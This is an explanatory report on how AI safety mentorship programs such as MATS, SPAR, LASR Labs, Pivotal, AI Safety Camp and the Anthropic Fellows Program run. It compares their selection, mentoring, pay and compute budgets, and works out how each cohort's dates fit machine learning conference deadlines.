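# Turning AI safety mentorship-program projects into conference papers

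## What are AI safety mentorship programs, and what counts as a conference paper?

An AI safety mentorship program is a short period of supervised research for people who are new to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants start and finish as a cohort, usually over two to four months. Each works on a project, alone or in a small team, under a researcher experienced in the field. The main programs are AI Safety Camp, MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Many of their projects are meant to become papers at machine learning conferences. Conference organisers set deadlines for the whole of machine learning, so each cohort has to fit around them.

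Programs use different terms for their participants. MATS, Pivotal and Anthropic call them fellows (MATS used to say scholars), and SPAR calls them mentees. This report uses "fellow" for all of them. The experienced researcher is the mentor, and fellows who share a set of dates are a cohort. At MATS, a mentor or group of mentors and their fellows form a stream. Several programs also employ research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and get past obstacles. Fellows do most of their work independently. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow can expect at least one hour a week with the mentor, messages in between, and usually a weekly meeting with a research manager. The main program lasts for a fixed period, after which some fellows continue into an extension phase with further months of support.

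A fixed end date separates these programs from a doctorate. A doctoral student who misses a conference deadline can submit to the next one while still enrolled, but a fellow may by then have lost the desk, the stipend and the weekly hour with a mentor. Applicants also can't join whenever it would suit the conference calendar, because such programs run once or twice a year and take applications only briefly (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*).

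### Where the programs came from

AI Safety Camp is the oldest of these programs and first ran in 2018. Anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to lead an online team. One year of a PhD, or an earlier program such as MATS, counts as enough experience, so a project lead may be only slightly more experienced than the team. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp described itself as primarily a training program, in which people learn by working on something concrete.

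MATS followed in late 2021. It began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative as SERI MATS, and "MATS" now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. It is closer to an apprenticeship with an established researcher. By its own count, 446 fellows worked with more than 100 mentors over four years.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, started in a student society, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), which brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for about a dozen projects in spring 2023. BASIS (2023) took the program's name and much of its material from a similar program at Stanford. The organisers thought MATS's very high bar for mentors left room for a program in which graduate students and MATS fellows with good project ideas supervised undergraduates. agucova (2024) announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* that Kairos,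 a new field-building organisation, would run SPAR from the spring 2025 round. The program grew from at least 80 projects in fall 2025 to over 130 in spring 2026.

London has two programs, LASR Labs and Pivotal, which share a co-working space called the London Initiative for Safe AI. LASR Labs, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs, puts its fellows into teams of three or four and has each team write one paper. Pivotal gives each fellow an outside mentor and a research manager. It had 129 alumni from seven cohorts when it advertised its summer 2026 round.

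The Anthropic Fellows Program is the newest of the six and the only one run by an AI developer. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025, and wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a research paper. The program now lasts four months and, by Anthropic's count, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its aim is also broader now, with fellows working towards public outputs such as a paper.

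### What each program offers

The table describes one recent round of each program, with some details taken from other sources. Anthropic's latest call gives the stipend only in a separate job description, so the stipend and location in the table come from its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts. The forty-hour week comes from the pilot. Pivotal pays the higher of its two rates to senior fellows. SPAR's pay entry is based on an older version of its website, which told applicants that mentees were not compensated, and its output entry is based on SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. The number of camp projects comes from AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*.

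| Program and round | Length | Hours a week | Location | Pay | Size | Stated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, January 2026 | 14 weeks | 10 | Online | No stipend funds at the time of the call | 27 public projects | Differs by project |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 | Remote | None, as of 2025 | 130+ projects | Mostly papers or preprints; a Demo Day |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | Not stated | London | £6,000 or £8,000, plus travel, weekday meals and help with housing | About 25 fellows | Typically a paper or policy brief |
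| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | Berkeley and London | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Not stated | Research plan and symposium talk |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | Full-time | London | £15,000, plus food and flights | Teams of 3–4; total not stated | Preprint, workshop paper or conference paper |
| Anthropic, January 2027 | 4 months | 40 | Berkeley or London | $3,850 a week | Not stated; 10–15 in the pilot | A public output, such as a paper |

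These terms change from round to round. MATS ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026, with a $15,000 stipend, and for 10 weeks in the autumn, according to its call for that cohort. Kairos expected no SPAR round between spring and fall 2026. In early 2026, AI Safety Camp was still raising money for a twelfth edition.

Programs of similar length can involve very different amounts of work. Over thirteen weeks, SPAR's limits allow for 65 to 260 hours. AI Safety Camp asks for about 140 hours, while a MATS fellow has 480 and an Anthropic fellow nearly 700. LASR Labs spends its first week choosing projects, which leaves a team of three or four about 1,400 to 1,900 hours in total for one paper, assuming a forty-hour week. A "three-month project" may therefore represent anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year of one person's full-time work.

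Fellows also need money for computing, because experiments on large models are expensive. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, and MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for its entire summer 2026 program.

Only LASR Labs requires a paper of every team. MATS traditionally asks for a research plan halfway through and a talk at the end, and some of its tracks, such as policy and founding new organisations, don't fit naturally at a machine learning conference. AI Safety Camp's projects vary even more. The project summaries it published for its eleventh edition include a YouTube channel with a target of 1,000 subscribers, a simulation of markets in computing permits with a checklist for regulators, and a map of the assumptions behind predictions of AI catastrophe, which the project lead expected to publish on a forum.

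### From forum post to main-conference paper

People in this field use "paper" loosely, and one piece of research can pass through several forms. For example, one of the camp's projects is about probes, which are simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behaviour. Probes may fail on data unlike the examples used to build them. Suppose a fellow trains a probe and finds that it does fail on such data.

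The quickest way to share a finding is a forum post, usually on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum. The post would need only one model, one probe and one graph of the failure. The fellow could write it in a few days, and readers would criticize it afterwards in the comments. Posts also suit negative results and arguments without experiments.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without peer review, usually on arXiv, a free online archive. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a research article, but not whether it is correct. The fellow would now have to describe the method closely enough for someone else to repeat it and explain how the finding relates to earlier work on probes. The authors decide how many more experiments to run, so a preprint can be anything from a thin write-up to a finished article that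 later appears word for word at a leading conference.

The workshop paper is the first step that involves peer review. A workshop is a meeting on one topic, usually a day long, held alongside a large conference but with its own organisers and reviewers. Papers are often four to nine pages long. Two or three reviewers read each one, the decision comes within weeks, and authors seldom get a chance to reply. Workshop organisers tend to welcome early work, so the probe's failure on two or three models, with a plausible explanation, might well be enough. Most workshops are also "non-archival", which means that the paper is not published in formal proceedings and the authors can still send a fuller version to a main conference.

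A main-conference paper must pass the conference's own full review. The three largest general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). They limit the main text to eight to ten pages, but appendices can be several times as long. Reviewers would expect the fellow to test several kinds of probe on models of different sizes, and to repeat the runs so that chance cannot explain the result. If the paper proposes a remedy, they will look for baselines, which are comparisons with existing remedies, and ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts contribute to the result. Reviewers also look for novelty, and may reject a sound experiment solely because it confirms what most people in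 the field already believed.

A program's publicity doesn't always make clear whether a paper appeared at a workshop or the main conference. LASR Labs writes that recent cohorts have "published at NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", which could mean workshops at all three or the main conference at the first two, though it lists main-conference papers separately elsewhere in the same call. SPAR says in one place on its website that most projects result in "papers" and in another that they result in "published papers or preprints". The second claim is much weaker because a preprint needs nobody's approval.

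### The stages of a conference cycle

A main conference takes submissions once a year. Authors usually register a title and abstract first and upload the full paper about a week later. The deadline is strict to the minute. The paper carries no names because the large machine learning conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. These conferences still allow authors to post a preprint under their own names in the meantime. Authors cannot have the same paper under review at another conference or journal.

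The organisers first reject papers that break the rules on length, format or anonymity. They assign each remaining paper to three or four reviewers, mostly researchers who have also submitted papers to the same round. They also assign it an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the discussion. The reviewers write their assessments and give scores over the next month or two.

Authors then have about a week, or longer at some conferences, to answer the reviews in an author response, or rebuttal. Much of the rebuttal is argument, but reviewers often ask for another baseline or model, so authors who can still run experiments are in a much better position. Reviewers may change their scores afterwards. The area chair weighs the scores and the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection, and senior organisers make the final decisions.

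Conferences take roughly three to four and a half months to decide on a submission. Most of the main programs in the table last no longer than that, so even a fellow who submitted on the first day would probably have left before the decision. Authors of accepted papers then prepare a final "camera-ready" version, restoring their names and making the changes they promised. The conference takes place two or three months after the decision. Most authors present their work at a poster session, where they stand beside a printed summary and answer questions, and a small minority give a talk. Authors of rejected papers can revise and submit to the next large conference, where new reviewers assess the paper from scratch.

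Workshops follow a shorter version of the same process. Their calls for papers open after the main conference has chosen which workshops to host, and their deadlines generally fall two or three months before the meeting.

### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, a conference talk previews work that is later published in a journal. Decades ago, computer scientists wanted to publish faster than journals allowed, so their conferences began reviewing complete papers and printing them in proceedings that served as the permanent record. Machine learning conferences follow the same practice. A journal may take a year or more and several rounds of revision, while a conference sets its decision date in advance. This matters a lot in a field where the models in an experiment can be out of date within months. Employers and doctoral programs now look for conference names on a CV, which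 gives newcomers another reason to submit to them.

Conferences decide faster than journals but leave less time for revision. A journal editor can ask for six more months of work and then accept the paper. A conference allows one short exchange before it accepts or rejects a paper, so one that needs another experiment may have to go through the whole cycle again. Machine learning also has respected journals, and one of them, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, has tried since 2022 to combine the two systems. It takes submissions year-round, and its reviewers judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims.

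## How are fellows matched with mentors, and who chooses the project?

At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, people apply to join an existing project. At LASR Labs and Anthropic, they join the program first and then choose among projects. MATS leaves the choice of project to each stream, so nearly every arrangement exists within it.

### MATS: a stream first, then a project

MATS picks its mentors before its fellows. According to Rocket, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), MATS's executives look for a varied range of research agendas when choosing mentors. They then select fellows to the mentors' specifications, because they consider mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The likely topics of a cohort's papers are therefore fairly narrow before anyone applies.

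For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. MATS (2026) described the process in an analysis of its own selection data. Applicants first gave their background, picked broad tracks such as theory or empirical research, and took a screening test graded by a language model. A language model then scored the materials of those who passed against rubrics. On the empirical track, the score combined research skills, technical skills and soft skills. The top 600 or so could apply to individual streams, whose mentors reviewed and ranked them.

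Until shortly before then, each stream had read all of its own applications. The central review saves mentors a lot of reading, but they still choose their fellows, and their criteria differ. Streams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills. Streams on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, put more weight on software engineering. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% with one mentor to 33% with another.

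None of this screening is very precise. Application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort, and those ratings don't measure publication. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. This may be partly because MATS can only compare people it admitted, many of whom had very high scores.

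Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs his own, longer selection process. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) advertised a five-week online exploration phase in February and March for about 32 applicants, about eight of whom would join the twelve-week program starting in June. In the winter 2023–24 version, trainees spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and the pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects in the main program. Those fellows started the main program with a question and some first results, so they could spend all of it on the remaining work.

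Elsewhere at MATS, fellows usually settle on a project after they arrive. The largest example is the "megastream", in which mentors from several organisations share one application. In summer 2026, MATS opened it with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects they wanted done. Fellows could also pitch their own. They then had about a week to try projects out, mostly by looking for early signs that an idea would fail, before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow had a project, with the person who pitched it as primary mentor. That leaves about eleven of the twelve weeks for experiments and writing. MATS used the same procedure for a stream of Anthropic mentors in its ten-week autumn program, which leaves about nine weeks.

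Smaller streams range from assignment to open discussion:

- The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave tactics to the fellow.
- A mentor in AI control proposes several projects by default, but will listen to a fellow's own ideas.
- In a stream on the mathematical theory of trust in AI, the mentor and fellows talk through his current research and aim to agree on a topic by the second week.
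- One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, subject to his agreement that the project is useful and viable.

In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), about a quarter of fellows said they had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a direction from a list or been assigned one, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. Several hundred fellows have taken part in the three years since, so I would not assume the same split today.

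Recent accounts suggest that most teams choose a project quickly. *The serious people are in War Mode*, a fellow's account of the January–March 2026 cohort, estimates that most teams spent up to two weeks looking at one or two projects before starting work. The fellow's own stream, Team Shard, spent about five of its twelve weeks on small trial experiments before settling on a project.

A project's scope can still change after the project is chosen. MATS (2026) describes fellows refining their questions and methods during the program, and the research plan isn't due until about halfway through. On the empirical track, MATS wants a project small enough to yield something concrete by the end, which may be a paper but may also be a set of tests, a software tool or a technical report.

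### SPAR: apply to a listed project

At SPAR the mentor writes the project proposal before any fellow is involved. SPAR asks for a project that a part-time team can do in three months and a clear explanation of how it would reduce catastrophic risk. Mentors usually have as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. Senior researchers can propose anything within SPAR's areas, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing work.

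Applicants browse the list and apply to projects one by one. The mentor writes the application questions, decides whom to interview or accept, and may turn everybody down. Demand is very uneven: in fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. In SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the organisers report how often applicants in that round got a place on at least one project:

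| Applications sent | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

Based on these figures, SPAR advises people to apply widely. The figures are consistent with each application being another chance, since different mentors judge each one separately. But the chance per application seems to fall as people send more. If each of a person's applications had the same independent chance, a 33% success rate for people who sent six to ten would mean roughly 4% to 6% per application, compared with 7% to 13% for people who sent one or two. People who send ten applications may also differ from people who send one, for example in how much they want a place.

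SPAR fellows don't need to use program weeks to choose a research question, because it is set before the team forms. All thirteen or so weeks can go to background reading, experiments and writing, though a fellow working the minimum of 5 hours a week may spend several weeks just learning the mentor's codebase and the earlier literature.

### LASR Labs: a week to judge projects, then a team

Applicants to LASR Labs don't choose a supervisor when they apply. When LASR Labs opened applications for winter 2027, it had not yet announced its supervisors. Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview, and successful ones start with "week 0", when they study and criticize a handful of proposed projects. At the end of the week they state their preferences, and LASR Labs sorts them into teams, each with a supervisor. Each team has the remaining twelve weeks to write and submit a paper.

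Fellows here have less say over the research question than in the freer MATS streams, and may not get their first choice. But the team knows from the start that it has to write a paper, and one member can run baselines while another drafts the related-work section. A fellow working alone would find it hard to do both in the last two weeks.

### Anthropic: mentors pitch and fellows shape

Anthropic's program works much like the MATS pitch session. Mentors present project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. For the pilot, Anthropic planned project selection and mentor matching for March 2025, with fellows starting properly in the middle of that month. Anthropic's latest call doesn't give the length of this stage. If we assume it takes about a week, as it does in the Anthropic stream at MATS, about sixteen weeks of the four months would remain. That would be the longest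 period of full-time work on a chosen question in any of the five programs.

### AI Safety Camp: bring a plan and recruit a team

AI Safety Camp scopes its projects in the autumn, months before the teams meet. For the January 2026 edition, it took proposals from prospective project leads until 28 September. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser and had until 19 October to improve their proposal. The organisers judged only the improved version. They considered how the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the lead had the skills and time to finish it. For one edition, an organiser reviewed 31 proposals and accepted 19, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page.

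The camp published the accepted plans on 25 October. Prospective team members had three weeks to apply, and leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. Work began on 12 January, fifteen weeks after the first deadline, and ran for fourteen weeks.

AI Safety Camp asks for a fairly detailed plan in its proposal template, covering the project's steps (including the first one), what could go wrong, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions. It also asks what the team will have produced by the end, such as a paper, a blog post or a web tool. A team usually has three to five people, including the lead, who has to understand the idea but need not have come up with it.

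### Does an early choice make a paper more likely?

Fixing the question in advance leaves more time for the project. A megastream project had eleven weeks and a Team Shard project had seven, and the four extra weeks could go to the additional models and repeated runs that main-conference reviewers expect. That doesn't necessarily mean programs should fix every question in advance.

The case for waiting is that a bad question can waste all eleven weeks. LASR Labs defends its week 0 by arguing that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Its argument is about value for safety, but a similar one applies to novelty, which conference reviewers do care about. The Team Shard fellow dropped two promising ideas after learning in casual conversation that other researchers were already pursuing them. A fellow who learns this in week three still has time to switch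 projects, but by week ten it may be too late to produce a paper.

Both arguments are inferences. The programs publish their timetables, but not how many papers came from assigned projects and how many from projects fellows devised. Comparing programs wouldn't isolate the effect of who chooses the project, because LASR's full-time teams differ from SPAR's part-time ones in most other ways too. Streams within MATS would make a better comparison, since their fellows have the same dates and similar support, but mentors who assign projects may pick different kinds of people from mentors who don't.

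### How much time mentors give

MATS sets an official minimum of one hour of mentor meetings a week, which comes to only 12 hours over a twelve-week program. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research nonprofit in Berkeley, often get two or three hours a week, while other mentors offer 30 to 60 minutes by default. One biosecurity mentor meets his fellow for half an hour every Monday and Thursday and says he won't debug code. A London research manager writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the usual meeting is 30 minutes a week, half the official minimum.

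These figures are mostly promises. The best measured figure is older: in winter 2023–24, fellows reported a median of 2.0 hours a week of communication with their mentor and an average of 3.0, so a few mentors gave much more time than the rest. "Communication" may include messages as well as meetings, so the survey doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figures.

SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week to supervise their whole team. A mentor with four fellows and two hours a week could meet each fellow alone for half an hour, or meet all of them together for longer. AI Safety Camp requires at least 10 hours a week from its leads, who work on the project themselves. Neither LASR Labs nor Anthropic states a number of hours in its latest call.

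Mentors would usually have to take extra hours from their own research. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of MATS mentors said that spending time on one more fellow would have reduced progress on their own projects. Much of the useful contact also happens outside meetings. The Team Shard fellow described mentors who were unavailable by default but had patches of free time on Slack, and advised others to reply immediately when a mentor messaged. The team's weekly presentation, which lasted just under an hour, was valuable but sometimes revealed that a full day's work could never have succeeded. A two-minute exchange earlier in the week might have prevented this.

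About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the research, while the others said theirs went into implementation details. Mentors who spent more time with fellows were not more likely to go into detail. Detailed attention probably matters most when a paper is nearly finished, because someone experienced has to notice a missing baseline before a reviewer does.

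### What research managers do for a paper

MATS used to offer fellows optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers. In a trial in autumn 2023, a staff member instead met weekly with each fellow of Ethan Perez, a mentor at Anthropic, to ask about their research, then sent Perez a report on their progress and problems. MATS liked the results and made this its main form of support. Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey in winter 2023–24, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

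Research managers' work now falls roughly into three kinds. They keep projects moving by checking on goals, tracking deadlines and asking what stands between a project and its completion. They help fellows use the mentor's time well, for example by preparing the weekly meeting. They also help directly with the paper. In its job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), MATS mentions feedback on papers and says that some managers have co-authored conference papers they supported. Its description for applicants also lists help with conference submissions and publication.

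Research managers can also hear about problems that a mentor may not. MATS considers mentors' endorsements when deciding who gets an extension, so a fellow whose experiments are failing has a reason to hide this from the mentor. The older coaching service kept its conversations private from anyone who evaluated fellows. Research managers, however, report to mentors, which makes them more useful for coordination but perhaps less safe to confide in. MATS planned from the start to pass on what a fellow confides only with the fellow's consent.

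Fellows and mentors both value the service, and the Team Shard fellow called it surprisingly helpful. It is harder to tell whether the service leads to more papers, because MATS offers it to nearly everyone and there is no obvious comparison group of similar fellows without a research manager.

### Company, nonprofit and university mentors

Mentors at AI companies can suggest problems from their own work, and often know which ideas other teams have already tried. Many also have a record of publishing with newcomers. When Anthropic launched its program, it reported about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, many of them published at leading venues. MATS says that fellows in its Anthropic stream frequently get funding and mentorship to finish a project afterwards, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. It doesn't give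 a count of these papers.

Fellows with a company mentor may not get access to the company's unreleased models. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, Anthropic's fellows mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. This limits some projects. Nanda argued in a comment on the winter 2023–24 retrospective that certain kinds of alignment research need direct access to frontier models. But using publicly available models probably helps with publication, because other researchers can repeat the experiments.

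The program often pays for computing as well. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on others, regardless of the mentor's employer. SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 to cover computing and other research costs. In early 2026, MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow. The Team Shard pair needed another $3,000, while a few fellows running reinforcement learning experiments spent more than $40,000 in three months.

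Nonprofits tend to have fellows work on a particular research agenda. ARC's fellows work in its offices on its approach to explaining neural networks mathematically, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with or learning from other researchers there. Most fellows work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. This gives them more people to ask and another project to turn to if one fails, but less uninterrupted time for any single paper.

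In a university group, junior researchers can share the supervision. In the Whittaker Lab's stream at MATS, which models the value of measures against pandemics, fellows meet weekly with their mentor and get roughly weekly help from a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student. Academics also submit papers routinely, so their fellows may get better advice on choosing a venue or answering reviewers. This is a guess based on how universities work, and many company researchers have the same experience.

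A mentor's employer is a rough guide at best. Team Shard's two mentors worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and one LASR supervisor is attached to both the University of Cambridge and Anthropic. Sometimes the resource that matters most falls outside these categories. The cybersecurity stream's mentors come from Asymmetric Security, a firm that responds to real attacks and has non-public records of them. The stream's fellows can build a benchmark from those incidents, which other researchers would struggle to do however much computing power they had.

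## Can a project of ten to thirteen weeks meet a conference deadline?

A project of this length can meet a conference deadline, but the cohort's start date matters nearly as much as its length. In 2026–27 the deadlines of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR fall 14 to 20 weeks apart, so a fellow who misses one waits longer for the next than the program lasts. Workshop deadlines fall in between and are much easier to meet.

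### The calendar for 2026–27

The 2026 submission deadlines were 28 January for ICML 2026, 6 May for NeurIPS 2026, and 25 September for ICLR 2027. The next deadline is 22 January 2027, for ICML 2027. Below, ICML's 2026 decision date comes from a third-party listing, *ICML 2026*, and the opening day of NeurIPS comes from another, *Conference Information*. ICLR's opening day is inferred from its workshop dates, since ICLR holds workshops on the last two days of a five-day meeting.

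| Conference | Abstract | Paper | Decision | Meeting | Suggested date for workshop papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 23 Jan 2026 | 28 Jan 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 6–11 July 2026, Seoul | 24 April 2026 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 Sept 2026 | 6–13 Dec 2026, Sydney, Paris and Atlanta | 29 Aug 2026 |
| ICLR 2027 | 18 Sept 2026 | 25 Sept 2026 | 16 Dec 2026 | 26–30 April 2027, San Francisco | 1 Feb 2027 |
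| ICML 2027 | 14 Jan 2027 | 22 Jan 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 31 July–6 Aug 2027, Rio de Janeiro | About 20 May 2027, if the gap is the same as in 2026 |

Deadlines fall at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", which for ICLR meant about 1 p.m. on 26 September in London and 5 a.m. in Berkeley. In 2026, ICML told authors it would give no extensions under any circumstances.

The cohorts' schedules line up quite differently with these dates. The counts for MATS's summer cohort assume that its twelve weeks began on Monday 1 June, and the count for NeurIPS 2027 assumes another deadline in early May.

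| Cohort | Next main deadline | Weeks from start | Relative to the cohort's end | Next workshop deadline | Weeks from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, 16 Feb–16 May 2026 | NeurIPS, 6 May | 11.3 | 10 days before | ICML, 24 April | 9.6 |
| MATS, June–August 2026 | ICLR, 25 Sept | About 17 | About 5 weeks after | NeurIPS, 29 Aug | About 13 |
| LASR Labs, 20 July–16 Oct 2026 | ICLR, 25 Sept | 9.6 | 3 weeks before | NeurIPS, 29 Aug | 5.7 |
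| MATS, 28 Sept–4 Dec 2026 | ICML, 22 Jan | 16.6 | 7 weeks after | ICLR, 1 Feb | 18 |
| MATS, 19 Jan–10 April 2027 | NeurIPS, early May | About 15 | About 4 weeks after | ICML, about 20 May | About 17 |

SPAR's spring round began 19 days after ICML's deadline and ended 10 days after NeurIPS's, so its fellows could aim for NeurIPS only by giving up most of the last two weeks. AI Safety Camp's schedule fit slightly better that spring. It ended around 19 April, so its teams could use all fourteen weeks and still have five days before the ICML workshop date and seventeen before the NeurIPS deadline.

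The summer teams at LASR Labs had the tightest schedule for a main conference, with eight and a half weeks after week 0 until ICLR's deadline. A team that couldn't finish by then had one other option during the program, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS), a smaller conference for work that leans towards statistics. According to its *Call for Papers*, papers were due on 6 October, ten days before the cohort ended.

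MATS's cohorts all end several weeks before a main deadline. The autumn program opened three days after ICLR's deadline and closed seven weeks before ICML's. The winter program will open five days after ICML's abstract deadline and only 13 days before the ICLR workshop submission date, so NeurIPS is its first realistic target. This timing lets fellows spend the whole main program on research, but they have to finish the paper afterwards, in the extension phase or in their own time. Anthropic's four-month cohort starting in January 2027 should finish at about the time NeurIPS usually takes papers.

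The MATS summer cohort was well placed to submit to NeurIPS workshops, because the suggested submission date of 29 August came about a week after the program ended. Since ICLR accepts papers from non-archival workshops, a fellow could send a short version of a paper to a workshop then and a fuller one to ICLR four weeks later.

Fellows can't always plan for a particular workshop from the start. NeurIPS (2026) announced its 102 workshops on 10 August, 19 days before the suggested submission date, so most fellows didn't know the topics when they chose their projects in June or July. ICLR leaves more time for 2027, with nine weeks between choosing its workshops and the suggested submission date. Conference organisers only suggest this date, and each workshop sets its own. NeurIPS required workshops to notify authors by 29 September, a month after its suggested date.

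### How many hours go into a paper

Calendar weeks are a poor measure of working time in part-time programs. A SPAR fellow can work at most 260 hours, of which about 225 fell before the NeurIPS deadline. That is less than half of a MATS fellow's 480 hours.

The division below is a hypothetical example of how one full-time fellow might complete an empirical project in exactly those 480 hours. Real projects vary widely, and many fellows start writing while their experiments are still running.

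| Stage | Hours | Full-time weeks | Weeks at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping: reading, small trials, settling the question | 60 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Experiments | 240 | 6 | 12 |
| Writing the first full draft | 100 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Revision: feedback, missing baselines, repeated runs | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 480 | 12 | 24 |

On these numbers, the ten-week autumn program at MATS is 80 hours too short, which is the length of the revision stage. A fellow would leave with a complete draft that nobody had yet critiqued, and would have seven weeks before the ICML deadline to get criticism and revise.

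A single SPAR fellow would need 24 weeks, even at the maximum of 20 hours a week. A team of four working 10 hours a week each has about 450 hours before the NeurIPS deadline, which is close to the required total, but they must spend some of those hours keeping each other informed. SPAR mentors write the research question before the team forms, which helps. A workshop paper is more realistic. If it takes half the work, one fellow working 20 hours a week could finish it in twelve weeks. That is within the program but after ICML's workshop deadline, so the fellow would have to wait until late August to submit to a NeurIPS workshop.

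A LASR team of three or four people, each working forty hours a week, puts in roughly 1,000 to 1,400 hours between choosing a project and the ICLR deadline. That is two to three times the total in the illustration. But the team still has little time, and it can't run a second experiment early if the design depends on the result of the first. Such teams do best with a question that splits into parts they can work on in parallel, such as running the same test on several models.

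These totals exclude the author response period. ICLR released reviews on 5 November and gave authors until 18 November to discuss them. When the reviews came out, LASR's summer program had been over for nearly three weeks and MATS's for about eleven. If a reviewer asked for another baseline, the fellow might already have been in a new job, without access to the program's computing budget.

### When a rejected paper can go out again

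Each of the three conferences is scheduled to send out its decisions shortly before the next one's deadline, but the gap is sometimes too short to use.

| Decision | Next main conference | Days until abstract deadline | Days until paper deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, 25 January | ICML 2026 | Two days too late | 3 |
| ICML 2026, 30 April | NeurIPS 2026 | 4 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2026, 24 September | ICLR 2027 | Six days too late | 1 |
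| ICLR 2027, 16 December | ICML 2027 | 29 | 37 |

ICLR's abstract deadline fell six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, and its paper deadline fell one day after, so a paper under review at NeurIPS would have had to be registered with ICLR before its result was known. The ban on parallel submissions was a further obstacle. AISTATS was easier for a paper that NeurIPS rejected, because the abstract was due five days after the decision and the full paper twelve days after. A second rejection there would cause a longer delay, though, because AISTATS announces decisions on 20 January, six days after ICML's abstract deadline.

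Authors now have much more time to revise a rejected ICLR paper for ICML. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 set decisions for 25 January, three days before ICML's deadline. For 2027, the gap is more than five weeks, long enough to add an experiment. Authors can also start before decisions, since reviews arrive well ahead of them. An author who sees poor ICLR scores on 5 November has eleven weeks to prepare for ICML. Similarly, ICML's 2026 reviews reached authors six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline.

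A fellow who began at MATS in June 2026 and submitted to ICLR would hear of an acceptance about 28 weeks after starting the project. If ICLR rejects the paper and ICML accepts it, the acceptance comes on 3 May 2027, in week 48. The fellow can meanwhile send a shorter version to an ICLR workshop, because the suggested submission date of 1 February falls nearly seven weeks after the main conference's decisions. NeurIPS and ICML don't offer this fallback, since their suggested workshop submission dates in 2026 fell before their main conference decisions.

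### Theory, governance and other venues

The illustration above describes an empirical project, where a fellow can plan a set of runs and estimate how long they will take. Theory is less predictable. MATS expects outputs on its theory track to take longer than empirical ones, and many fellows to continue refining their results after the program. The track's projects include formal models of agency and trust, and MATS describes finding the right formalization as part of the work. A fellow may therefore do nothing wrong and still spend eight weeks on definitions without proving a theorem.

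At the end of the program, MATS accepts a technical report or a conceptual write-up from theory fellows. If they want to publish, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions year-round, may be a better target than the next conference. Since October 2025, some TMLR papers have also been eligible for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In June 2026, TMLR introduced annual limits on submissions per author, which slightly restricts this option.

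Governance projects may have no experiments, but NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. Its track for evaluations and datasets might suit a fellow who builds a benchmark. In 2026, the position track had the same May deadlines as the main track. NeurIPS doesn't let authors switch tracks after submitting, so a team has to decide beforehand whether its paper is an argument or a study.

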